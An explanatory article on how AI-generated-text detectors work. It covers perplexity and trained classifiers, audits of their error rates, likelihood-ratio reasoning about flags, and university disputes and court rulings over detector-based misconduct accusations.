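A perplexity detector reduces a text to one number, using a formula that its designer chose in advance. A trained classifier converts the text into many numbers, combines them using millions of adjustable weights, and outputs a probability for each label. During training, a program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on texts whose labels it knows:

loss = −log₂ p(correct label)

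A classifier's loss on a human-written text is 0.15 bits if it assigns a 0.9 probability to the text being human-written, and 3.3 bits if it assigns only 0.1. This is the surprisal formula applied to the label instead of the next word, so two texts with identical perplexity can get very different scores.

The classifier may still learn predictability indirectly. If the machine texts in its training data use more stock phrases than the human texts, it can learn to treat those phrases as a sign of machine writing, and stock phrases also lower perplexity. Many classifiers are also built from language models trained to fill in missing words, so they start with information about which words fit a context.

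They can also learn patterns unrelated to authorship. In one example from Adam and colleagues, a human text from a collection of scientific papers is all lowercase, with stray spaces around the punctuation, while its machine counterpart is formatted normally. A classifier trained on many such pairs could do well just by checking for capital letters. The company cleans its training data to remove these clues.

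### Do detector scores track log-perplexity?

In the Czech study of learners' essays, Al Ali and colleagues tested whether detectors depend on predictability by correlating each detector's scores with log-perplexity, separately for human and machine texts. This method doesn't require access to the detectors' code. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that scores rise along an exact straight line as log-perplexity falls.

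Human and machine texts must be analyzed separately. Suppose a perfect detector gives every human text a 0 and every machine text a 1. On the study's press and book collection, with equal numbers of human and machine texts, its scores would have a correlation of about −0.90 with log-perplexity, even if it never used predictability. Within each group, the correlation would disappear.

The researchers tested their word-frequency classifier, their trained Czech model and the commercial detector Plagramme. The average correlations between log-perplexity and the detectors' scores were negative but no stronger than −0.2. At that strength, log-perplexity accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores.

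The correlations were stronger for texts by Meta's Llama 3.1 than for the other machine texts, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Plagramme missed 35% of the Llama texts but only 4% of the GPT-4o texts in the same kind of writing. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that the trained model and Plagramme may detect patterns specific to GPT models and rely on vocabulary when those patterns are absent.

These results are good evidence against heavy reliance on predictability, but they don't rule out a smaller role. Classifier scores often cluster near 0 or 1, which leaves little variation within each group and can weaken a correlation. Plagramme scored at most 100 documents per collection, so chance could shift each of its correlations by about 0.1. The study didn't include GPTZero, Pangram or Turnitin, any of which could behave differently.

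### Audits with older human writing

For someone choosing a detector, its error rates matter more than its method. Two independent audits measured false positives on human texts written before ChatGPT existed. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago collected 1,992 passages from novels, news, blogs, résumés and two kinds of reviews, all from before 2020. They then had four language models generate passages of similar length and content. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5.

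| Detector | Human texts flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| Open classifier trained on GPT-2 | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Pangram made no errors on 1,992 passages, which is an excellent result, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. Confirming the company's figure of 0.01% would take around 30,000 human texts with none flagged.

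The 95% in the last row needs checking before it is taken as evidence that training alone guarantees nothing. An OpenAI classifier also trained on GPT-2's output flagged under 2% of the Reddit posts in the study of autistic writers. A row like this one would result if the classifier gave nearly every text a high probability of being "human" and the audit's software recorded that as the probability of "machine".

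Epoch AI tested newer versions on 495 passages of about 500 words each, from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. When Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a short, plain prompt, no detector missed more than two of 297 texts. When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Miss rates were highest for scientific writing, at 24% to 29%.

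Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict on these imitations as a miss because a model had written the whole text. Counting it as a detection would lower the miss rate to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

Originality.ai flagged about 10% of Epoch AI's fiction passages but only 0.25% of Jabarian and Imas's novel excerpts. Jabarian and Imas had chosen the threshold to suit their texts, and the two audits used different versions of the detector and different fiction. GPTZero objects in *AI Detection* that audits often treat detectors as if they never changed and leave out the version number. Its example is a study, also covered by eSchool News (2025), that compared five people experienced with generative AI to five detectors, including Pangram and GPTZero. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to good results, which may not hold after the next update.

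GPTZero's own tests compare trained classifiers with zero-shot detectors. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught none of the machine-generated research abstracts and 42% of the essays, while GPTZero caught at least 97% in every genre. But Adam and colleagues ran Binoculars with two Llama 2 models instead of its usual Falcon pair, and the choice of scoring models can change its results greatly. The paper's main text and appendix also describe different test texts. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how large GPTZero's advantage is.

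### Research abstracts before and after ChatGPT

Error rates are harder to measure on recent writing because nobody knows which authors had help from a model. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (August 2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues dealt with this by comparing 306 published English abstracts from 2013 to 2015 with 336 from 2023 to 2025. The abstracts came from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology.

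Gemini 3 Flash then produced three new versions of each abstract: one revised from the abstract alone, one revised with the article also provided, and one written from the article alone. Karr and colleagues ran every version through Pangram and GPTZero with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the share flagged.

| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
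|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Revised from the abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Revised with the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Researchers could have used a chatbot to write or edit the 2023–25 originals, so the flags on those abstracts are not confirmed errors. Chatbot use probably explains at least some of them, because both detectors flagged none of the 306 older abstracts, so academic prose alone doesn't usually trigger a flag. Karr and colleagues set out this reasoning, but elsewhere they call the later rates inconsistent with the vendors' claims of under 1% false positives. That comparison would be valid only if the flags were errors. The results on the older abstracts, where errors can be counted, fit the vendors' claims.

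The later flags were very uneven across fields:

| Originals, 2023–25 | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so a tendency to mistake theological prose for machine text is unlikely to explain the later flags. If Pangram had wrongly flagged 26.6% of older abstracts, the chance of it passing all 74 would have been less than one in a billion. Something must have changed between the periods, such as the amount of AI help or the way theologians write.

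The detectors are also somewhat more sensitive to AI editing in theology. Pangram flagged 92% of the recent theology abstracts that Gemini had revised without access to the article, compared with 74% of the chemistry ones. That difference is much too small to explain why it flagged theology originals about 13 times as often as chemistry originals. Theologians may have used chatbots more than chemists did, or let them change more of the text, but the study has no record of whether or how either group used them.

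Karr and colleagues also found that scores rose with the share of long words and of words from a standard academic vocabulary list, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. Scores fell slightly as numbers and symbols became more frequent. These correlations cover both the originals and Gemini's versions, so they may partly reflect the words Gemini tends to add. When they averaged all versions of each paper, the correlations fell to between 0.07 and 0.15. Karr and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, so their study can't show whether either detector depends on it.

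Whether a flag on a revised abstract is a mistake depends on what the detector is supposed to find. A person did the research and wrote the first draft, but a model chose much of the final wording. Karr and colleagues describe the lightest revision as a stand-in for permitted AI assistance, but they asked Gemini to rewrite the abstract to "sound better and more human-like", which goes well beyond correcting grammar.

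GPTZero's own figures for such text are much higher. Adam and colleagues report that the detector labeled 90% of 4,631 model-polished human texts as polished and another 5% as AI. Unlike Karr and colleagues, they excluded texts that the model had barely changed, which may explain part of the difference. The company's test texts may also have been more like the detector's training data.

Rewriting the machine-generated versions with other software sharply reduced detection by both products.

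### Which criticisms of perplexity carry over?

Famous passages are mainly a problem for detectors that calculate perplexity, which can flag the US Constitution because a language model has memorised it. Memorisation doesn't directly affect classifiers that don't use perplexity. About half of Jabarian and Imas's human passages came from old novels on Project Gutenberg, a common source of training text for language models. Pangram flagged none of those excerpts, and GPTZero flagged 0.45% with a threshold chosen for novels. Few novels are copied as widely as the Constitution, though, so the most famous documents still need a separate test.

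Both kinds of detector have trouble with text from unfamiliar models, because a perplexity detector needs a suitable scoring model and a classifier needs suitable training examples. Plagramme's misses on Llama text are one example, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can do poorly on text from weaker, older models such as GPT-2. GPTZero says its detector often recognises text from new models without an update. Turnitin publishes a list of models whose text it can detect, and the newest entries date from March 2026.

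Short texts also remain difficult for trained classifiers. On passages under 50 words, GPTZero's AUROC fell as low as 0.78 for some combinations of genre and source model. Pangram did better, with a minimum of 0.96.

Evidence about one detector or genre is a poor guide to others. Originality.ai's false positives in the Epoch AI audit were mostly fiction, whereas a perplexity threshold would be more likely to flag encyclopedia articles and thesis abstracts. The kinds of text a classifier gets wrong depend on its training data, so users can't work them out from a formula.

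Bias against second-language writers also has to be measured separately. Plagramme's results on the TOEFL essays show that a detector can be biased against these writers without relying on predictability. Pangram and Turnitin say they train on second-language writing, which could reduce the bias. But neither the two audits nor the study of abstracts reports separate results for second-language writers, and a low overall false positive rate could hide a much higher one for them.

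## What does a low score show about who wrote a text?

A low perplexity score shows that the scoring model found a text easy to predict. It is evidence of machine writing only if such a score is more likely when a machine wrote the text than when the person who submitted it did. Statisticians measure the strength of this evidence with the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the score if a machine wrote the text / probability of the score if this person wrote it

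A ratio of 20 means the score is 20 times as likely if a machine wrote the text as if a person did. A ratio of 1 favours neither explanation, and a ratio below 1 favours a human author.

A perplexity score alone doesn't show how likely such a low score would be if a machine had written the text, or if the supposed author had. Estimating these probabilities requires scores for machine texts produced for a similar task and scores for that person's own writing. Detector makers usually offer a rough substitute, the error rates they measured on large collections of texts. With those rates, the likelihood ratio of a detector's flag is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

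### From a flag to a probability

A likelihood ratio describes how far the evidence should move an opinion, but the result also depends on the starting point. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 10% of the essays in a course are machine-written (starting odds of 1 to 9) and that a detector flags 80% of those. The table shows the results for 1,000 essays at two false positive rates. The higher rate, 61%, is the average for the TOEFL essays that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023.

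| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 61% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine essays flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Human essays flagged | 9 of 900 | 549 of 900 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 80 | 1.3 |
| Chance that a flagged essay is machine-written | 90% | 13% |

With the lower rate, a flag is strong evidence. With the higher one, it raises the probability only from 10% to 13%.

The share of machine-written essays matters just as much. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) considers a detector that catches 95% of machine essays and flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of all essays are machine-written, only about 16% of the flagged essays are machine-written. If half of all essays are machine-written, the figure is 95%.

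Teachers seldom know what share of writers used AI, but it can be high. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. The program prohibited AI use, but GPTZero labelled at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of the 2025 applicants. It flagged 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT. If that error rate still held in 2025, fewer than 1 in 100 of the flags would have been wrong. At the same error rate, if only 1% of applicants had used AI and the detector caught 80% of them, about half the flags would have been wrong.

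This calculation is still needed when a detector displays "98% AI-generated". Schnell points out that the number could be a rescaled model score, a share of sentences or a probability calibrated on some other collection of texts. It can be the probability that a machine wrote this essay only if it was calculated using a realistic share of machine-written essays.

### The average writer and the actual one

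A general threshold compares a text with the writing of people on average. The person under suspicion may write quite differently.

Suppose machine essays for an assignment average a log-perplexity of 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a submitted essay scores 2.3. If scores follow bell curves, the likelihood ratio is the height of the machine curve at 2.3 divided by the height of the human curve there. The table uses invented figures for three possible human curves.

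| Human writing used for comparison | Average | Standard deviation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a machine, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students in the course | 3.0 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 39% |
| Student A | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Student B | 3.2 | 0.3 | 85 | 90% |

The score is strong evidence against Student B but no evidence against Student A, who normally writes this predictably. A detector with a threshold of 2.5 would flag both essays without showing this difference.

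### Machine-written or machine-edited?

The ratio also depends on what "a machine wrote the text" means. Schnell describes one writer who asks a chatbot only to correct grammar, another who accepts its outline but writes every sentence, and a third who rebuilds each paragraph of a machine draft. A detector scores the final wording in all three cases, but a school may want to know who supplied the ideas or whether the student broke a rule.

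Karr and colleagues tested detectors on research abstracts from 2013–2015 and on versions that a model had either revised or written from the article. Pangram flagged 97.4% of the written versions and 64.4% of the revised ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. For GPTZero, the ratio was about 2.2. Neither product flagged any of the unaltered abstracts, so a flag on such a text is good evidence that a model affected the wording, but weak evidence about whether the model revised a draft or wrote the whole abstract.

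### When two detectors agree

A second detector adds evidence only to the extent that its errors are separate from those of the first. The likelihood ratio for two flags is

first detector's ratio × (chance that the second also flags a machine text / chance that it also flags a human text)

Both probabilities in brackets apply to texts that the first detector has already flagged. Suppose each detector catches 80% of machine texts and flags 1% of human ones. A flag from the first detector gives a ratio of 80 and raises the probability that a machine wrote the text from 10% to 90%. If the detectors' errors are independent, a flag from the second raises the ratio to 80 × 80 = 6,400 and the probability to 99.9%. If the second detector is a copy of the first, its flag changes neither number.

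Real pairs of detectors fall between these two cases. If the second detector flags 90% of the machine texts that the first flagged and half of the human texts that the first flagged, it multiplies the ratio by only 1.8. The probability is then 94%.

Two perplexity detectors are likely to make the same errors because they respond to the same property. If a student uses a small range of common words, the essay gets a low score from both. This may explain why all seven detectors in the 2023 study agreed on some of the TOEFL essays.

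*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested whether detectors make errors independently. For the detectors in the study, false flags on human text were independent, but misses on machine text had a correlation of 0.27 on the RAID benchmark. The overlap was larger between Pangram 4 and an open model from the same developer: Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine texts that the open model missed, but only 4% of those the open model caught. According to the paper, treating these two as independent would count the same evidence twice. The independence of false flags on human text may not hold for two perplexity detectors on second-language essays.

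Any two accurate detectors will agree often, so you can't tell from agreement alone whether they make the same errors. Karr and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores, but they calculated it across originals and machine versions together, so much of it probably reflects real differences between those two kinds of text.

When the two independent detectors disagree, both results count as evidence. If one flags an essay and the other passes it, the combined ratio is 80 × (20%/99%), or about 16. The probability that a machine wrote the essay is then 64%, compared with 90% based on the flag alone. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that writers who dispute an accusation may point to such conflicts, and the lower probability gives them reason to do so.

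Repeated checks make it more likely that a student will be wrongly flagged. If a student submits 40 essays and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 33%. When the errors come from a student's style, they are not independent. Fewer students are then wrongly flagged, but those students are flagged repeatedly, which can look like a pattern of cheating.

### How well could any detector do?

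Some researchers have asked what a detector could achieve with perfect knowledge of how people and machines write. They measure the difference between the two with total variation distance, or TV. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It can be calculated from individual texts:

TV = ½ × Σ |machine's probability of the text − people's probability of the text|

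The total variation distance is 0 if the two sources produce each text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text. Suppose only three essays are possible. People write them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a machine with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.3. A detector that flags only the third essay catches 50% of machine essays and flags 20% of human ones, a difference of 0.3.

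No detector can do better than that difference. The texts a detector flags are themselves a set, so

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this to derive a limit on AUROC. On a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, the detector's curve can't rise above the line "false positive rate + TV". The space between that line and the top of the graph is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area from the whole square gives

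AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column is the stricter measure. At a distance of 0.5, the AUROC can still be respectable, but a detector that rarely mislabels human texts would miss about half of the machine texts.

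Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder because better models will imitate human writing more closely. They found that text from larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to human web pages than text from smaller ones, and that larger networks also came closer to the distribution that generated some synthetic data. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because instruction tuning can move a model's writing away from the human distribution even as the model becomes more capable.

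The limit applies to the best possible detector, which would use the likelihood ratio of the full text. Schnell notes that a cruder score, such as perplexity, can lose some of the separation between the sources but can't create any. The perplexities of machine and human text may therefore overlap heavily even when the texts differ in other ways.

### Would more text help?

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a distance that is small for a single text can become large for many texts taken together. Suppose a machine uses some phrase in 55% of its essays and people use it in 45% of theirs, so the distance on this feature is 0.1. Guessing the source from whether one essay contains the phrase is right 55% of the time. With 100 independent essays from the same source, guessing from whether more than half contain the phrase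 is right about 84% of the time, and with 400, about 98%.

The number of samples needed to tell the two sources apart generally grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between them, so halving the distance quadruples the number. As long as the distance is above zero, enough independent samples will distinguish the sources.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a simple classifier based on word counts. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two texts from the same source. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent text would raise the AUROC from 0.73 to only about 0.81, so part of the increase probably has another cause.

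In a later version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the sentences in a document are related, and that a teacher can't ask a student to write many essays for one assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues had allowed for related samples, but their formula requires more samples when they are related. Both points fit the evidence on short texts that longer passages help, though less than the same number of independent tokens would.

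More text can make a wrong result more likely if the detector uses the wrong human distribution. Suppose Student A's essays average 2.4, the machine's 2.2 and the course's 3.0, and the threshold is 2.6, midway between the machine and the course. Averaging more of Student A's essays brings the result closer to 2.4, which is below the threshold, so the detector becomes more likely to flag the student, who wrote all of them. More samples would help only if the detector had a baseline for Student A's own writing.

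### When the student's writing is unknown

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, starts from the premise that each student's writing has its own distribution, rather than all human writing sharing one. The university doesn't know a student's distribution when it checks a single essay, and some students may write much more like a machine than others.

Take a student whose distribution is within a distance δ of the machine's. The earlier inequality, applied to that student, gives

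student's false positive rate ≥ true positive rate − δ

Now suppose that a share π of students are within that distance. Even if the detector never flags any of the others,

average false positive rate ≥ π × (true positive rate − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within 0.05 of machine text and the detector catches 80% of machine essays. The average false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%. If 10,000 students each submit an essay they wrote themselves, the detector will flag at least 750 of these essays on average.

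For the students in the overlap, a flag is almost no evidence of machine authorship. Its likelihood ratio is at most 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07, which would raise a 10% suspicion to less than 11%. Garland also considers a university that promises every student a false positive rate of no more than 1%. If the student whose writing is closest to the machine's is at a distance of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays.

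Even if models never improved, the same problem would arise if some students happened to write like one, and no improvement to the detector could remove the limit.

### How large is the overlap?

The derivation is sound, but the 7.5% depends on an assumed overlap that nobody has measured. Garland acknowledges this and chose the figures to produce false positive rates similar to those reported in earlier studies, so the example isn't separate evidence for those rates.

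Garland argues, partly from the error rates on the TOEFL essays, that an overlap of 5% to 20% is plausible at diverse universities. But those rates show only that the early detectors' scores overlapped. For example, the perplexity curves for Student A and the machine have a total variation distance of about 0.26, so a perplexity detector that catches 80% of the machine's essays must also flag at least about 54% of Student A's. A detector that uses other features of the text might still separate the two easily.

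The case for a small δ is also weak. Garland cites distances of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 between human and machine text overall, and treats the overall distance as a maximum for students in the overlap. But an appendix to the same paper correctly states that the distance for a pooled group can't exceed the average distance of its members. Suppose half the students always write essay X, the other half always write essay Y, and a machine writes each essay half the time. The pooled human distribution is then identical to the machine's, so the TV distance between them is 0, but each student's distance from the machine is 0.5.

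This correction doesn't help a detector that knows nothing about the student. In the example, such a detector that catches 80% of the machine essays also flags 80% of the human ones. Garland also shows that, in such cases, a group's average false positive rate is at least the true positive rate minus the distance between the pooled group and the machine. But the correction does show that knowing the student can help, because if someone who always writes X submits Y, the essay isn't that student's usual work.

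Measured error rates can also limit the size of the overlap. Rearranging Garland's formula gives

π ≤ average false positive rate / (true positive rate − δ)

Pangram flagged none of Karr and colleagues' 306 older abstracts, so its false positive rate on such texts is probably below 1%. If so, with a 97.4% detection rate for new abstracts and δ at 0.05, the overlap is at most 0.01/(0.974 − 0.05), or about 1%. If the overlap were 10%, as in Garland's example, Pangram should have flagged about 28 of the older abstracts.

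The admissions essays give a similar estimate. GPTZero flagged 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT. If it catches at least 80% of machine essays, the overlap is again at most about 1%. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS, another English exam. GPTZero gave them free access to its detector, but Pangram had an even lower false positive rate, 0.3%.

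These results are good evidence that the overlap can be small for polished writing of a few hundred words. But applicants to a competitive program and people who publish papers are not typical students. Garland expects more overlap in tasks such as summarising an article in 500 words, which leave both students and machines less choice. A university could test this by running a detector on confirmed human work from each student group and type of task, and on machine texts for the same tasks.

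### Evidence from outside the text

A student's earlier writing can improve the bottom half of the likelihood ratio. Forensic linguists, who study language as legal evidence, have long compared disputed texts with a person's known writing. According to Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, the method assumes that people have distinctive habits that stay stable enough to compare. The combination of habits matters more than any single one. For example, twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked the Unabomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's writings.

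*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) describes the ratio in such cases as similarity divided by typicality. An unusual habit found in both the disputed text and the suspect's writing is strong evidence, while a common one is weak evidence. The alternative author is usually another person. When it might be a chatbot, the comparison also needs machine texts, because an essay might differ from a student's earlier work due to a tutor's help, a new subject or a year of practice.

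A few earlier essays give only a rough idea of how someone writes. If Student B's average of 3.2 came from four essays, allowing for the uncertainty in that average would reduce the likelihood ratio from 85 to about 39. The essays must also be similar in genre and free of machine help, which is hard to guarantee for anything written since 2022.

Drafts, notes and revision histories provide information that the finished text doesn't contain. Suppose 70% of students who wrote their own essay can produce a convincing revision history, compared with 10% of those who submitted a machine-generated one. Producing a history then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, for machine authorship. If a flag with a ratio of 80 had already raised the probability of machine authorship to 90%, producing a history would lower it to 56%. Failing to produce one has a ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, and would raise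 the probability from 90% to 96%. These rates are invented, and real ones would depend on whether students knew in advance to keep their drafts.

Such records are also less likely than a second detector to repeat the first detector's error, since a limited vocabulary doesn't make a revision history look suspicious. But a student could fake them by slowly retyping a chatbot's answer and adding a few corrections. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* suggests keystroke logs or video recordings of the writing session, which would make faking harder but would also mean watching students while they write.

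An oral explanation lets a teacher base each question on the student's last answer. Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a person from a machine through conversation. A teacher might ask why the student chose an example, where a fact came from, or whether the argument still holds under a new assumption. The answers test understanding more directly than authorship, because a student can study a machine's essay before the meeting, and an honest student can freeze under pressure. Students working in a second language may also explain their essays less fluently than they wrote them. A teacher who mistakes their hesitation for ignorance would put them at risk of false accusation, as a perplexity threshold does.

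## How have universities, publishers and courts used such scores?

Universities mostly use detector scores to open misconduct inquiries, and some editors use them to screen submissions. The best-documented disputes involve Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram, which their makers now describe as trained classifiers. Evidence of faults in these products therefore doesn't count against perplexity, or vice versa.

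Perplexity probably played a part in a 2023 dispute at the University of California, Davis. GPTZero, which used perplexity and burstiness until that autumn, flagged a student's work. The student was cleared after producing the edit history from Google Docs, according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a list kept by a company that offers help with essays. The student also showed that GPTZero flagged the Declaration of Independence and the Bible. This showed that the detector could be wrong about famous texts, but only the edit history was evidence about the student's own work.

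### The Adelphi ruling

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay on Christianity and Islam. Newby is autistic and had worked on the essay with a tutor from the university's support program. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%, meaning that it labelled every sentence as AI-written. The score does not measure how likely those labels are to be correct.

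The professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero and reported Newby for misconduct. According to Newsday, Oelze wrote that the essay "does not carry the voice that I associate with Orion", and Adelphi pointed to his ten years of grading papers. The two disagreed about what Newby had said when they met. Oelze recorded that Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant with generative features, but Newby said a tutor had helped with grammar.

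Newby's parents ran the essay through ZeroGPT and Grammarly's AI detector, and both classified it as human-written. Adelphi's academic integrity officer still upheld the accusation, ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop and then rejected the appeal. A second offence could have led to expulsion. The family sued, and Newby's mother put the cost at six figures.

On January 28, 2026, the judge, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from Newby's record. New York's Supreme Court is a trial court, despite its name. In a case like this, it asks only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. Marber found that Adelphi had done both:

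- After the finding, Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and suggested that Newby tell the office again that AI had not written the essay. Marber held that this email undermined the accusation.
- Adelphi did not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, as its code of conduct required.
- The integrity officer did not consider the results from the other two detectors.
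- The same officer decided both the case and the appeal.

Marber's ruling doesn't decide whether Turnitin is reliable or who wrote the essay. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* went further than the ruling when it reported that the court found Newby had not used AI.

Adelphi should have weighed the two contrary results, but they were not strong evidence of innocence. An accused student can try several free detectors and submit only the favourable results. Nothing in the ruling suggests that the Newbys did this, but a panel would need to ask whether a student had.

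### Minnesota and Yale

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over an August 2024 exam that prohibited AI tools. Four graders suspected that Yang had used one, and a faculty member who entered the questions into an AI program found its answers comparable to Yang's.

Accounts differ on how much a detector mattered in a University of Minnesota expulsion. *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025), an opinion article in Minding the Campus, claims that the hearing relied heavily on GPTZero, which was by then a trained classifier, according to the company. But Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. It accepted that the graders could recognise AI writing, and its other reasons were irrelevant sources, missing citations,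 repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. Brown's account is more reliable on this point because it follows the appeal ruling.

The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026, finding that substantial evidence supported it. Yang had objected that the hearing admitted unreliable evidence, including an AI-probability score, but the court found that the university had not breached its procedures. Because the panel had set such evidence aside, the outcome doesn't show whether GPTZero was right. Nothing in Brown's account suggests that anyone measured how often the graders mistake human writing for a machine's.

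Thierry Rignol, an executive MBA student at Yale, sued the university in 2025. According to the complaint, as described in Crowell's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia*, Yale flagged his final exam with GPTZero, probably also the trained version. The flag led to an investigation, and Yale suspended him for a year. Archer Law's *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* notes that the stated reason was reportedly a failure to be forthcoming during the investigation, not cheating. Rignol alleges that officials pressured him to confess and discriminated against him as a non-native English speaker.

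The judge refused to block the suspension while the case continues. According to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension*, she reasoned that money could make up for any harm if Rignol won. Her decision also did not settle whether the score is reliable.

GradPilot lists six American lawsuits. A parent filed the latest in May 2026, after Turnitin scored a school essay as 76% AI. No court has ruled in any of the six on whether a detector is itself unlawful. The decisions have mostly depended on whether the school gave the student a fair process.

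### Complaints in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales can take complaints to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). In July 2025, the OIA published summaries of six complaints about alleged AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

In one OIA case, a university gave an autistic student a zero after a panel decided that the student had used AI. The student replied that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university later accepted as the student's own work. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* says the panel had considered the substance of the essay as well as the software's report. The OIA still upheld the complaint because the university had not properly considered all of the student's evidence, including essay plans. The university then reconsidered the case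 and found no misconduct. The software is not named and could have used either method.

The earlier false flag suggested that the detector's false positive rate on this student's writing might be well above average, which would make a new flag weaker evidence.

In another case, a result from Turnitin, a trained classifier, led to an oral examination. The university decided that the student, who spoke English as a second language, had not shown a good understanding of the coursework, and gave it a zero. The student said that a long delay before the examination had affected their recall, and that they had used Grammarly believing the rules allowed it. The OIA also upheld this complaint.

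In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) describes a student with English as a second language who told a panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

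Aformeziem writes that a substantial body of research shows that AI detectors are biased against non-native English writers. But the best-known study, by Liang and colleagues, did not test Turnitin, so a university would need evidence about the product it uses. Turnitin's own tests found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words.

### Why some institutions withdrew detectors

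OpenAI withdrew its own detector after less than six months. This classifier, newer than the GPT-2 detector used in several of the studies described earlier, was a language model trained further on pairs of human and machine texts on the same topics. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it caught 26% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. A flag was therefore only about 2.9 times as likely for a machine text as for a human one.

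OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) warned at the tool's launch in January against using it as the main basis for a decision. The classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and could not judge highly predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it. No detector that sees only the finished text can solve that problem. OpenAI took the classifier down on July 20, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

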